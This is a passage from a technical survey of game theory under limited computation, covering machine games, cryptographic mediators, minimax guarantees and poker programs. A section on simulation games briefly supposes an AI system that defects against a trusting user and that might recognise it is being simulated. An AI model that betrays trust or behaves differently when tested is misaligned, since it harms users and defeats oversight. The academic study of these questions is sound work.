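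In equilibrium, a player keeps a state for punishing defection only if it also uses that state for something else. In one of Rubinstein's examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Both players start by defecting and begin to cooperate only after seeing the other defect. If one defects later, the other punishes it by returning to the starting state. They cooperate from the second round on and average 3. Neither player can do as well with one state, since always defecting averages 2.5 against this strategy and always cooperating averages 0.

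However, this works only if players cannot change machines during the game. If they could, each would delete the defecting state after the first round. Rubinstein proved that full cooperation is then impossible. The players either defect forever or take turns being the only one to cooperate. If they take equal turns, each gets an average payoff of 2.

In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) found that even with a price on memory, if players can choose their automata at random, the equilibria again cover every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what they can secure alone.

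### Discounting payoffs by computing time

*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) discounts a player's payoff for each step of computation, so a player who computes for t steps receives the usual payoff multiplied by (1 − δ)ᵗ. The rate δ depends on the player's patience and the computer's speed. If a player's payoff halves every second, δ is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ on a computer that performs 10⁶ steps a second and about 7 × 10⁻¹³ on one that performs 10¹².

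Fortnow and Santhanam study what happens as computers get faster and the discount rates approach zero. A pair of programs is a uniform equilibrium if, in this limit, neither player can gain by switching to another fixed program. The programs can read the discount rates and adjust accordingly.

One application is a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob tries to factor it. Before discounting, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. In ordinary game theory, Bob always wins, because factoring takes only computation, which the theory ignores. With discounting, the winner depends on how hard factoring is. If Alice's discount rate is ε, then Bob's is εᶜ for some constant c, which allows his computer to be much faster than hers.

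Suppose ε is one in a million and c = 2, so Bob's rate is 10⁻¹². Alice sends a random number about 50,000 binary digits long. Writing it down takes about 50,000 steps and lowers her payoff by about 5%. Bob can get 1 immediately by giving up. If he factors the number in t steps, he gets 2 × (1 − 10⁻¹²)ᵗ, which is more than 1 only if t is less than about 7 × 10¹¹. As ε shrinks, Alice's number gets longer, and this limit on t grows only polynomially with the number's length. Fortnow and Santhanam proved that if factoring is hard on average for numbers that Alice can generate quickly, then some uniform equilibrium gives her 2 and Bob 1. If factoring is easy on average, Bob wins in every uniform equilibrium, provided c is large enough.

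Even if factoring is hard, Bob wins in another equilibrium. Alice sends the number 2, and Bob uses a slow program that would factor anything. Alice cannot gain by sending a harder number, because Bob's program would eventually factor it and her payoff does not depend on how long he takes. But taking that long would ruin Bob's payoff, so his threat to factor any number is empty. Fortnow and Santhanam expect Alice to choose the equilibrium she prefers, since she moves first.

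The result also requires Bob to use the same program for every discount rate. If he could choose a new one for each rate, he would use one with a built-in table of the factors of every number Alice might send. Looking up the answer is quick, but the table grows exponentially as ε shrinks. Discounting penalizes running time but not program size, so a realistic model also needs some limit on size.

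Discounting can also create an equilibrium where none existed. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the larger number wins 100. In ordinary game theory, this game has no equilibrium because a player can always name a larger number. Under discounting, a uniform equilibrium exists, but both players spend so long producing enormous numbers that their payoffs approach zero. Fortnow and Santhanam proved that every two-player game with bounded, computable payoffs and a countable set of actions has a uniform equilibrium.

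### Stability and the difficulty of finding an equilibrium

All these definitions concern whether players would want to change their programs, not how they found them. Rubinstein explicitly leaves out the cost of computing the best rule of behavior. Halpern and Pass also leave out the cost of working out which program is best, and suggest their model suits players with enough experience to know how all the programs behave.

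Finding an equilibrium can be hard even in an ordinary game, where payoffs don't depend on how much the players compute. If two players have 1,000 moves each, checking a proposed equilibrium takes only a few million operations, because it only requires calculating each move's payoff against the other player's strategy. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but doesn't give an efficient way to find it.

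In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD. A typical problem in this class involves a network of exponentially many points joined by one-way links, with at most one link into each point and one out. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another endpoint, which must exist. Following the path always works, but it could take exponentially many steps. An efficient method for finding Nash equilibria would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently, which most researchers consider unlikely but nobody has ruled out. Yue and Mengrui note that the original result covered games with four or more players, and that Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended it to two.

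If no efficient program can find an equilibrium, we have little reason to expect players to reach one on their own. But the result concerns the hardest games, and equilibria are easy to find in many others. For example, linear programming efficiently finds an equilibrium in any two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, if the table of payoffs is small enough to write down.

When computation lowers a player's payoff, even checking an equilibrium can be difficult, because one has to rule out every program that might do as well with less computation. In the factoring game, confirming that Bob should give up requires assuming that factoring is hard. A best response may also be impossible to compute. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) proves that some programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have no best response that a program can carry out.

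Players don't always have to find an equilibrium themselves. Halpern and Pass consider a designer who publishes a recommended program, such as a cryptographic protocol. If no player can gain more than ε by replacing it, and finding or installing another program would reduce a player's utility by more than ε, everyone keeps the recommended one.

The programs could also do the search themselves. Fortnow and Santhanam's existence proof uses programs that treat payoffs as falling much faster with computation time than they really do. This leaves a much smaller game, which the programs can solve before their actual payoffs fall noticeably. The method works in the limit, but at realistic discount rates the small game might be too crude to be useful. Halpern and Pass propose a model in which a player starts with a few familiar programs, including one that looks for more, and can decide at any time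 whether to keep looking. Like metareasoning, this raises the difficulty of deciding how much to think.

### Can a cost function explain anything?

Halpern and Pass point out that any computable set of strategies can become an equilibrium if every alternative carries a large enough penalty. Machine games are therefore open to the same objection as resource-rational models, that a theorist can choose the penalties to fit any behavior. Halpern and Pass reply that people do keep using strategies they know are not the best, because changing takes effort. They also argue that specific assumptions about the penalties, such as a penalty for using memory, restrict behavior even though the general framework does not.

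Rubinstein argues in his defense that every economic model makes very special assumptions, including models of perfectly rational agents. He regards a model as a kind of story that can clarify ideas, not as a way to predict the future. This is a reasonable defense of his own examples, but it does not help determine which cost function describes real players.

Plausible cost functions can lead to opposite conclusions. Tit for tat is an equilibrium in Halpern and Pass's model, which assigns it no cost because the program sees the opponent's last move and needs no memory. It is not an equilibrium in Rubinstein's model, which assigns a cost to its two states. The games also differ in length, but the main difference is in what has a cost. As with resource-rational models, researchers therefore need independent evidence of the costs.

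Some of that evidence could come from giving players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma a counter that shows how many rounds remain, as Halpern and Pass suggest. If having to keep track of the round prevents people from defecting at the end, the counter should make them defect more. If their behavior doesn't change, that would count against the explanation.

Halpern and Pass's account of tennis is harder to test. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that professional players switch between serving left and serving right too often for their choices to be random. Halpern and Pass suggest that randomizing well takes concentration, and that receivers would lose concentration by trying to exploit the pattern. But the pattern is simple. If a server switched sides 55% of the time, a receiver who always guessed a switch would be right 55% of the time. The explanation works only if always guessing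 a switch takes more concentration than the advantage is worth, and testing that would require measuring both.

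## What can players limited to polynomial time achieve with cryptography?

Machine games lower a player's payoff for the computation it uses. Cryptographers usually let players compute without losing payoff, but only in time polynomial in the security parameter k, which is typically the length of the keys that protect their messages. Under this limit, two players can sometimes both get higher payoffs than they could if each had unlimited computation.

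### Equilibrium up to a negligible gain

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, call a pair of efficient strategies (σ₁, σ₂) a computational Nash equilibrium if

u₁(σ′₁, σ₂) ≤ u₁(σ₁, σ₂) + negl(k)

for every efficient strategy σ′₁, and the same holds for player 2. Here u₁ is player 1's expected payoff, and negl(k) is a negligible function of k. The name is the same as in machine games, but here computation has no price.

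In *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010) describe a simple game. Player 1 picks a string x of n bits and sends f(x), where f is a one-way permutation, a function that rearranges the n-bit strings and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Player 2 then guesses x, winning 1 from player 1 if the guess is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. With unlimited computation, player 2 always wins. For players limited to polynomial time, choosing strings at random is an equilibrium, even though player 2 then almost always loses. If n is 100, a random guess is right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

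The definition ignores negligible gains because there is often no best efficient strategy. For every efficient program, there may be another that runs slightly longer and does slightly better (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, 2015). For example, Player 2 could test n² strings, or n³, and every further test slightly raises the chance of winning.

They also show how efficient players can use cryptography in place of physical objects. In one of their games, player 1 seals one of two choices in an envelope, player 2 makes a choice, and player 1 then opens or destroys the envelope. Player 1 wins if the envelope is open and the choices differ. Players who are far apart can use a commitment scheme instead. Player 1 sends a string that fixes the choice without revealing it to any efficient program, and later sends a key that reveals it. A player 2 with unlimited computation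 could read the choice from the string and would always win, but an efficient player 2 cannot tell the strings for the two choices apart.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman prove that if the cryptographic version represents the envelope game in a precise sense, every Nash equilibrium of the envelope game corresponds to a computational Nash equilibrium of the cryptographic one. A designer can therefore analyze the players' incentives in the simple game and check the cryptography separately. The cryptographic version can also have equilibria that the envelope game lacks. For example, if both players gain when their choices match, player 1 can choose at random and commit with a key that player 2 already knows, so that player 2 can read the choice and match it.

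### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or dare. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013), in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, use these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which one player dares and the other swerves. In a third, each player swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then earns 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and daring earns the same amount, 2/3 × 7. Both players dare, and so crash, one time in nine.

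They can do better with a trusted mediator who picks a pair of moves at random and privately tells each player only its own move. If each player does best to obey when the other obeys, the distribution of moves is a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Suppose the mediator is equally likely to pick any of the three outcomes without a crash. Each player then earns (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5 on average. A player told to dare knows that the other will swerve, so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. A player told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or dare, so obeying earns 4 on average and daring earns 3.5.

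The mediator could raise the average payoff to 5.25 by choosing the outcome where both players swerve with probability 1/2 and each of the other two outcomes with probability 1/4. No correlated equilibrium can give both players an equal payoff higher than this, because a player told to swerve would now earn 14/3 on average whether or not they followed the advice.

The advice has to be private, because if both players knew the mediator had told both to swerve, each would want to dare. This makes it hard to replace the mediator with conversation. Imre Bárány proved in 1992 that two players with unlimited computation who talk before the game can reach only averages of Nash equilibrium payoffs. In chicken, players who earn the same can therefore get at most 4.67 each. Bárány's own substitute for a mediator requires at least four people in the conversation.

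### Replacing the mediator

Dodis and colleagues proved that two efficient players can get the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium by exchanging messages before the game, provided that secure two-party protocols exist. They also designed a fast protocol for games like chicken, in which the mediator picks a pair of moves from a short list. Both players, called the Preparer and the Chooser, know the list, and the Preparer also has a secret key for decrypting messages.

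1. The Preparer shuffles the three pairs, encrypts each move separately and sends the encrypted list to the Chooser.
2. The Chooser picks a position at random, takes the Preparer's encrypted move at that position, turns it into a fresh encryption of the same move, and sends it back.
3. The Preparer decrypts the message and learns its own move.
4. The Preparer reveals all the Chooser's moves in their shuffled order, with the random numbers used to encrypt them. The Chooser reads the move at its position and checks it by repeating the encryption.

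The second step requires an encryption scheme that lets anyone re-encrypt a message without reading it, as several standard schemes do. After the last step, each player knows its own move and can infer no more about the other player's move than it could from the mediator's advice. For example, a Chooser whose move is to swerve sees two positions at which it swerves. The Preparer dares at one and swerves at the other, but the Chooser cannot tell which is which.

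Either player might send a message that breaks the protocol, so Dodis and colleagues add proofs to the first two steps. The Preparer gives the Chooser a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted list is a shuffled copy of the agreed one and reveals nothing else. The Chooser proves that its message came from an entry on the list. The players can complete all these steps in five messages.

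The Chooser would have to break the encryption to learn the Preparer's move. The Preparer cannot discover the Chooser's position no matter how much it computes, because a fresh encryption of "swerve" looks the same whichever position it came from. The Preparer could encrypt a false list, such as three copies of the pair in which it dares, but then it would have to get the Chooser to accept a false proof.

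A player could also stop halfway. The other player would then hold the one who stopped to its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff that one player can force on another. In chicken, the other player does this by daring, which leaves the one who stopped with at most 2. Dodis and colleagues proved that every piece of advice in a correlated equilibrium is worth at least the minmax payoff to the player who receives it. In chicken, even the advice to swerve is worth 4, so neither player gains by stopping.

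### Empty threats

A punishment deters a player only if the punisher would carry it out. In chicken, the threat is credible, since a punisher who dares against a player who swerves earns 7. In other games, the minmax punishment also hurts the punisher, who may prefer to forgive, so the threat is empty. Game theorists usually exclude empty threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means the strategies must form an equilibrium after every possible sequence of moves, including those that never occur if both players follow the plan.

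This requirement is too strong for players with limited computation. In the permutation game, for any message player 1 might send, some short program prints the right answer. But no efficient strategy can be the best reply to every message, so almost no cryptographic protocol could meet the requirement.

Gradwohl and colleagues show that it is too weak to require only that a strategy do well after most messages. They change the permutation game so that both players get 2 if both send a string of zeros, and both lose 2 if only one does. Suppose both plan to choose at random among the other strings. Player 1 then gets almost 1, player 2 loses almost 1, and no efficient program does noticeably better against a typical message. But player 1 should send zeros, because player 2 would then do better to answer with zeros, getting 2 instead of losing 2. Player 2's plan to answer with another string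 is therefore an empty threat, but the requirement allows it because player 1 never sends zeros when both follow their plans.

Gradwohl and colleagues therefore define empty threats directly. A player faces an empty threat if it could gain by deviating, assuming the other player then responds rationally instead of carrying out the threat. In a threat-free Nash equilibrium, no player faces an empty threat, but players may still make mistakes that threaten nobody. For example, player 2's failure to reverse f is a mistake by the standards of perfect rationality, but player 1 is happy with it.

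Halpern and colleagues instead adapt sequential equilibrium, a standard refinement for games with hidden information. They group the histories that an efficient player cannot tell apart and require each strategy to do best on average over the group. For any one commitment string, some program has the right answer built in, but no efficient program does noticeably better on average over all the strings than it would by guessing. Their definition is closer to ordinary game theory and also covers games with more than two players.

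### Which punishments are credible?

Players can avoid empty threats by punishing a player with the Nash equilibrium that is worst for that player, since neither player can gain by departing from a Nash equilibrium. Gradwohl and colleagues use this method to let players choose fairly between Nash equilibria. Suppose a game has one equilibrium with a payoff of 4 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, and another with these payoffs reversed. Player 1 commits to a random bit, player 2 announces a random bit, and player 1 opens the commitment. They play the first equilibrium if the bits match and the second if they differ, so each player's average payoff is 2. If player 1 dislikes the result and refuses to open the commitment, they play the equilibrium that gives player 1 a payoff of 0.

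Players who use a mediator usually want more than an average of Nash equilibria, as in chicken. Hubáček and colleagues proved that two players can replace the mediator without empty threats only if every piece of advice is worth at least as much to its recipient as that player's worst Nash equilibrium. Chicken meets this condition, because each player's worst equilibrium is worth 2 and no advice is worth less than 4.

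Some games fail this test. Suppose a mediator's plan gives a player 10 on average, but one piece of advice leaves that player expecting only 7, and the game's only Nash equilibrium gives 9. A player who receives the bad advice has no reason to fear a credible punishment, because the equilibrium would give it more than following the advice. Hubáček and colleagues constructed games like this for every number of moves per player from four up. Delivering both players' advice at the same moment would not solve the problem, because the disappointed player can wait until just before the moves and then send the other everything it has seen. The two then have no secrets to coordinate with, and the only credible way to continue is to play the Nash equilibrium.

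### Finding equilibria in repeated games

Cryptography can also make equilibria easier to find. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game played once is PPAD-complete. Repeated games have many more equilibria, since players can sustain almost any pattern of play by threatening to punish whoever departs from it. Michael Littman and Peter Stone used this fact in 2005 to find equilibria of two-player repeated games. But in 2010, Christian Borgs and colleagues proved that with three or more players, finding even an approximate equilibrium can be as hard as in a game played once.

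The punishment is harder to organize when several players have to carry it out. Suppose two players want to punish a third. The target names heads or tails, and each punisher shows one side of a coin. The target gets 0 if both punishers show the side it did not name, and 1 otherwise. If the punishers toss separate coins, the target averages 0.75, and no other pair of independent strategies holds it lower. If they choose one side at random and both show it, the target averages 0.5. Linear programming efficiently finds the best joint punishment, but to carry it out the punishers need shared random numbers that the target does not know.

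Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, supply these numbers with public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key but lets only the owner of the matching secret key read it. The players need no separate channel for their messages:

1. Everyone repeats a fixed sequence of moves.
2. If someone deviates, the others use their moves in the next rounds as a code for 0s and 1s. They publish their keys in this code, and one of them sends the others an encrypted random seed.
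3. They use the seed to generate pseudorandom numbers, which determine their joint punishment in every later round.

The deviator sees every move but cannot efficiently predict the next one, so the target in the coin example would still average about 0.5. Halpern and colleagues proved that if secure public-key encryption exists, an efficient algorithm can find such an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of sufficiently patient players.

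This doesn't contradict the earlier hardness result, because Borgs and colleagues allowed deviations that use unlimited computation. With unlimited computation, a target could decrypt the seed, know both punishers' moves, and earn 1 in every round. The players in their model also had no memory in which to keep a secret key.

Punishing forever may be an empty threat too, so the paper gives a second version in which the punishment ends after a limited time. In this version, the players also keep changing their keys. For any published key, some program has the matching secret key built in, but the program can gain only while the players use that key.

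### Secure protocols and willing players

Cryptographers and game theorists judge differently whether a protocol can replace a mediator. Cryptographers assume that some players are honest and others are malicious, and they call a protocol secure if malicious players can do no more harm and learn no more than they could with the mediator. To prove this, they describe a simulator, an efficient program that communicates only with the mediator and can reproduce any harm done through the protocol. Game theorists consider a protocol a good substitute if players who would use the mediator honestly are also willing to follow the protocol.

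In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Halpern and Pass (2008) proved that the game-theoretic and cryptographic standards for replacing a mediator with a protocol nearly coincide once computation can affect payoffs. They call a protocol a universal implementation of a mediator if, in every game, players who are willing to use the mediator are also willing to run the protocol. This includes games where computation lowers a player's payoff. Under mild assumptions about payoffs, universal implementation is equivalent to a variant of cryptographic security in which the simulator must use the same amount of computation as the malicious player it imitates.

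The game-theoretic standard implies privacy, although privacy is not an explicit part of its definition. Suppose a protocol leaks some of Alice's information to Bob. In some game, Bob could use that leak to benefit himself and harm Alice. In that game, Alice would be willing to use the mediator but not the protocol, so the protocol would fail the standard.

So protocols that have to work in every game are no easier to design for selfish players than for malicious ones. A designer who knows more about the players may be able to use a simpler protocol. Halpern and Pass mention players who prefer to compute less and players who do not want to be caught cheating.

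### What if one player can break the encryption?

In the protocol for chicken, a Chooser who can read the encrypted list can always pick the pair in which it dares and the Preparer swerves, rather than picking a position at random. The Chooser then earns 7 instead of 5, and the Preparer earns 2. The Preparer sees nothing wrong, because the protocol allows any position. Even a Preparer who suspected this at this stage would still swerve as instructed, since that is the best reply to a player who dares.

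If the Preparer has unlimited computation, it gains nothing by examining the Chooser's message. The method for choosing between two equilibria also protects against extra computation by only one of the players, player 1. If the commitment can be opened in only one way, player 1 cannot change its bit later, however much it computes. But a player 2 with enough computation to read the committed bit can choose whether its own bit matches, and so earn 4 every time instead of 2 on average. If players know which of them has more computation, they should give that player the role of encrypting or committing.

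Dodis and colleagues suggest two encryption schemes, ElGamal and Goldwasser–Micali, both of which a large quantum computer could efficiently break. The players could switch to another scheme, but they would still need a hardness assumption. Hubáček and colleagues proved that if efficient players can earn 2 each by talking in a game like the one with payoffs of 4 and 0, then one-way functions exist. One-way permutations are one kind of one-way function. The proof turns any such conversation into a fair coin toss between people who do not trust each other, which earlier work had shown requires one-way functions.

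In a version of chicken with payoffs of (15, 15), (6, 21), (21, 6) and, for a crash, (0, 0), a mediator who chooses evenly among the other three outcomes earns each player 14 on average. Hubáček and colleagues proved that polynomial-time players can match this by talking to each other, without a mediator, only if oblivious transfer is possible. In one form of oblivious transfer, a sender transmits a bit that arrives half the time, and never learns whether it arrived. Cryptographers generally regard the existence of oblivious transfer as a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. If one-way functions exist but oblivious transfer is impossible, the players can still choose fairly between Nash equilibria, but they cannot average 14 each without a mediator.

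In a one-shot game, the encryption has to last only until both players have moved. Someone who breaks it later can learn the Preparer's move but cannot change anyone's payoff. The repeated game needs longer protection, because a deviator who recovers the seed can avoid the punishment in every round that remains.

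## What can an agent guarantee against an opponent with more computation?

Cryptography protects players only from opponents who cannot break it. Other guarantees hold against any opponent, however much it computes, but to get them the agent needs private randomness or the ability to solve the game.

### The diagonal argument

In matching pennies, an opponent that can run a deterministic agent's program can predict every move and win every round. Lattimore and Hutter's environment defeats computable agents in the same way, by diagonalization.

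The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 to show that no computable rule for learning from experience can detect every computable pattern. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it eventually converges to the correct predictions on every such pattern. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives a short proof that no computable predictor is universally reliable. For any predictor of 0s and 1s, we can define a sequence in which each term is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. For example, if the predictor starts with 0 and then always predicts that the last term will repeat, it is wrong about every term of the obvious pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

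A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each bit it predicts, so the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. Legg concludes that a predictor able to learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must be about n bits long. A short predictor can still learn some very complicated sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a million random digits followed by endless 0s, a predictor that always outputs 0 will be right about every digit after the first million. Reversing a bit also takes almost no time, so a similar result holds for running time. Oesterheld and colleagues used the same idea to prove that a BRIA needs more computation than the hypotheses it covers.

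### Private coins

Legg points out that randomizing does not help a predictor do better than chance, because the sequence can always continue with the bit the predictor is less likely to output. But an agent that tosses a fair coin for each prediction will be right half the time on average, even if an opponent with unlimited computation has read its program and designed the sequence to defeat it.

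A minimax guarantee is the average payoff that a strategy secures no matter what the opponent does. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that in any finite two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, the best average payoff a player can guarantee equals the lowest one the opponent can hold that player to. No strategy can do better than this payoff against a strong enough opponent.

The right probabilities are not always equal. Suppose the agent wins 3 if both players show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 2 if they differ. Showing heads with probability 3/8 earns

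3/8 × 3 − 5/8 × 2 = −1/8 if the opponent shows heads, and

5/8 × 1 − 3/8 × 2 = −1/8 if the opponent shows tails.

The agent can produce this probability with three coin tosses. It then loses only 1/8 per round on average against any opponent, whereas a deterministic agent whose moves the opponent can predict loses 2 every round.

The guarantee holds only if the results of the coin tosses stay private. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays each move in rock-paper-scissors with probability 1/3. An opponent who learns only these probabilities gains no advantage, but one who can predict the robot's random number generator wins every game. The agent also has to work out the right probabilities, which takes a few lines of algebra in matching pennies but centuries of processor time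 in some forms of poker.

### A secret seed

An agent with only a few truly random bits can use them as the secret seed of a pseudorandom generator. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and nobody knows a better attack than trying every seed. A machine that tests 10¹⁸ seeds a second would need about 10¹³ years to try all 2¹²⁸, which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Adding one bit to the seed doubles this time but hardly affects the agent's own work.

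An opponent with unlimited computation can infer the seed from the agent's moves. In each round of matching pennies, it computes the agent's next move under every seed consistent with the moves so far, and predicts the more common one. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining seeds, so the opponent can be wrong at most 128 times. In a match of a million rounds, it would finish at least 999,744 wins ahead.

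If the agent used the 128 random bits directly as its moves, they would protect it against any opponent, but for only 128 rounds. Using the bits to seed the generator protects the agent for far more rounds, as long as the opponent cannot try every seed or find a faster way to predict the moves.

### Learning and hiding

Logical inductors, BRIAs and game programs that train against their past opponents all defend themselves by learning which strategies work against them. But by the diagonal argument, a learner that relies on a deterministic program must use more computation than any strategy it is guaranteed to resist.

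Other agents hide what they are about to do. An agent can do this by tossing a private coin, which requires no knowledge of the opponent and takes the same amount of computation however much the opponent computes. Encryption and secret seeds can also hide an agent's plans, but only from an opponent with limited computation.

Hiding alone doesn't exploit an opponent's mistakes. Against someone who always shows heads, an agent that tosses a fair coin breaks even, while a simple learner soon wins almost every round. An agent can get most of both benefits by learning which move has done better and favoring that move when it randomizes. Averaged over 10,000 rounds, an agent using a standard rule of this kind loses at most about 0.012 per round against any opponent that cannot predict its coins, and wins at least 0.988 per round against one who always shows heads.

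### When the guarantee is worth little

A minimax guarantee assumes that the opponent will do as much harm as possible. This is reasonable when one player wins what the other loses, but it can be far too pessimistic when both could gain by cooperating.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a game in which Alice can keep her $100,000 savings in the bank or let a company's AI system manage the money. If the system cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and the company split evenly. If it defects, the company takes all $150,000. Alice can guarantee herself a payoff of zero by keeping her money in the bank. The company can't guarantee itself more than zero either, because Alice can refuse the deal. Both would be $25,000 better off if Alice could trust the system, but she refuses in every equilibrium.

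### Paying to simulate another player

Suppose the company gives Alice part of the system's source code, and she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it and find out what it will do. The system cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. If it defects with probability d, Alice's average payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are

- 25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts it without checking, and
- 25(1 − d) − 7 if she runs the simulation and hands over her money only if the system will cooperate.

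These are equal when d = 0.07. The company gets 25 from cooperating whether or not Alice checks, and gets 150 from defecting only if she doesn't. It is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting when Alice trusts the system without checking one time in six.

In this equilibrium, Alice runs the simulation five times in six and the system defects 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would run it just as often, but the system would defect only 1% of the time and she would gain $23,750. If it cost more than $20,000, she would do better to keep her money in the bank. Being able to simulate the system doesn't guarantee that the players reach the better equilibrium, because there is still another in which the system would defect and Alice refuses it.

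Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, letting one player simulate the other for a small deduction from its payoff creates an equilibrium that is better for both. In games where one player wins what the other loses, simulation can only favor the simulator. Their model assumes that a simulation predicts even the results of coin tosses, so in matching pennies an opponent who gives up 0.1 to simulate nets 0.9 in every round.

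In other games, an agent can benefit from being predictable. In the following game, Ann chooses a row and Ben chooses a column, with Ann's payoff first:

| | Ben plays left | Ben plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Ann plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is the better move for Ben whatever Ann does, so Ann plays down and gets 2. But if Ann always simulates Ben before she moves, Ben should play right. Ann will then play up, which gives her only 1 and raises Ben's payoff from 1 to 2. Ann would be better off if she couldn't simulate Ben.

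Simulation can also hurt both players. In another example from the paper, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One then protects the profits with a four-letter password, which the other could try to guess to steal the money. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to prison, so guessing isn't worthwhile. If the potential thief could easily simulate the other person's choice of password, the theft would succeed. The other person would expect this and refuse to start the business.

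### When the simulator cannot predict the coins

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues studied what happens when a simulation reveals a robot's probabilities but not its coin tosses. Their trust game is similar to Alice's. Cooperation pays each player 20, while defection costs Alice 100 and pays the robot's owner, Bob, 100. A simulation costs 2.

Suppose Bob plans to use a robot that always cooperates. He would gain by replacing it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after seeing these odds. He can keep lowering the rate to 100/120, or 83.3%, where Alice gains nothing on average from trusting the robot. But then she can't recover the cost of the simulation, so she has no reason to run it. In the only equilibrium, Alice refuses the deal, as she would without simulation. Private coins protect an agent from an enemy who can predict its program, but here they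 also prevent Bob from proving that his robot is trustworthy.

The problem is less severe if Alice has the option of partially trusting the robot. Suppose that under partial trust, each player gets 10 if the robot cooperates, while Alice loses only 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers partial trust to full trust. Bob does worse under partial trust, so he has a reason not to lower the rate below 88%. At that rate, full trust still earns Alice about 5.9 on average, before subtracting the simulation cost. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob occasionally uses a robot that always defects, but both players still profit if the simulation cost is low enough.

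These models assume that the program Alice examines is the one she will deal with. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that a company could supply false source code or change the program later, and that a capable AI system might recognize a simulation.

### Trade between players with unequal computing power

In the simulation games, only one player can predict the other. In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) consider two players who each commit to an endless sequence of moves. A player's computing power is the exact length of the pattern that its sequence must repeat.

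In this version of matching pennies, the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Suppose one player repeats heads-tails and tries to match an opponent who repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, each move in the shorter pattern meets each move in the longer pattern exactly once, so the average result is the same as if the opponent chose tails at random two-thirds of the time. The first player wins half the rounds but could win two-thirds by always showing tails, a gain of 1/6 per round. With longer patterns whose lengths differ by one, the players can get as close to equilibrium as they like.

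If the patterns have the same length, the players cannot approach an equilibrium, because one of them wins at most half the rounds and could switch to a pattern that wins every round. Li and Deng generalized this result to players whose computing powers keep growing and become nearly equal in relative terms. Such players can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if their pattern lengths differ from some point on.

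This advantage of inequality depends on the rule that players must use their full power. If they can also choose shorter patterns, at least one player can always raise the share of rounds it wins by at least one-third by changing its pattern, however much power either of them has. If the player with the longer pattern wins less than two-thirds of the rounds, it can switch to a pattern as long as its opponent's and win every round. If it wins at least two-thirds, the opponent can reverse all its own moves and win at least two-thirds instead of at most one-third.

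Li and Deng call a failure to reach equilibrium "trade" because the players keep adjusting their strategies. The name refers to a classical theorem that rational people with the same prior beliefs will not trade on private information, since each would take the other's willingness to trade as a sign that the deal is bad. But two players can keep changing their strategies without exchanging anything, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI agents will trade in real markets.

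The players in this model also have no private coins. If they did, each could toss one to choose between heads and tails, and they would be in equilibrium regardless of their computing power. Li and Deng reply that AI systems typically use pseudorandom numbers generated from a fixed seed, and that these sequences eventually repeat. An opponent can exploit this only if it can work out the seed or the pattern.

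### How exploitable are poker programs?

Two-player poker is a good test of minimax guarantees because one player wins what the other loses and both have private information. A program that could compute an equilibrium strategy would at least break even on average against any opponent, provided the players took turns acting first.

In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy for limit hold'em, a version of poker with fixed bet sizes, against which an opponent with more computation has almost nothing to gain. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, report that the game has about 10¹⁴ decision points. Computing the strategy took more than 900 years of processor time, spread over many processors, and storing it takes 11 terabytes.

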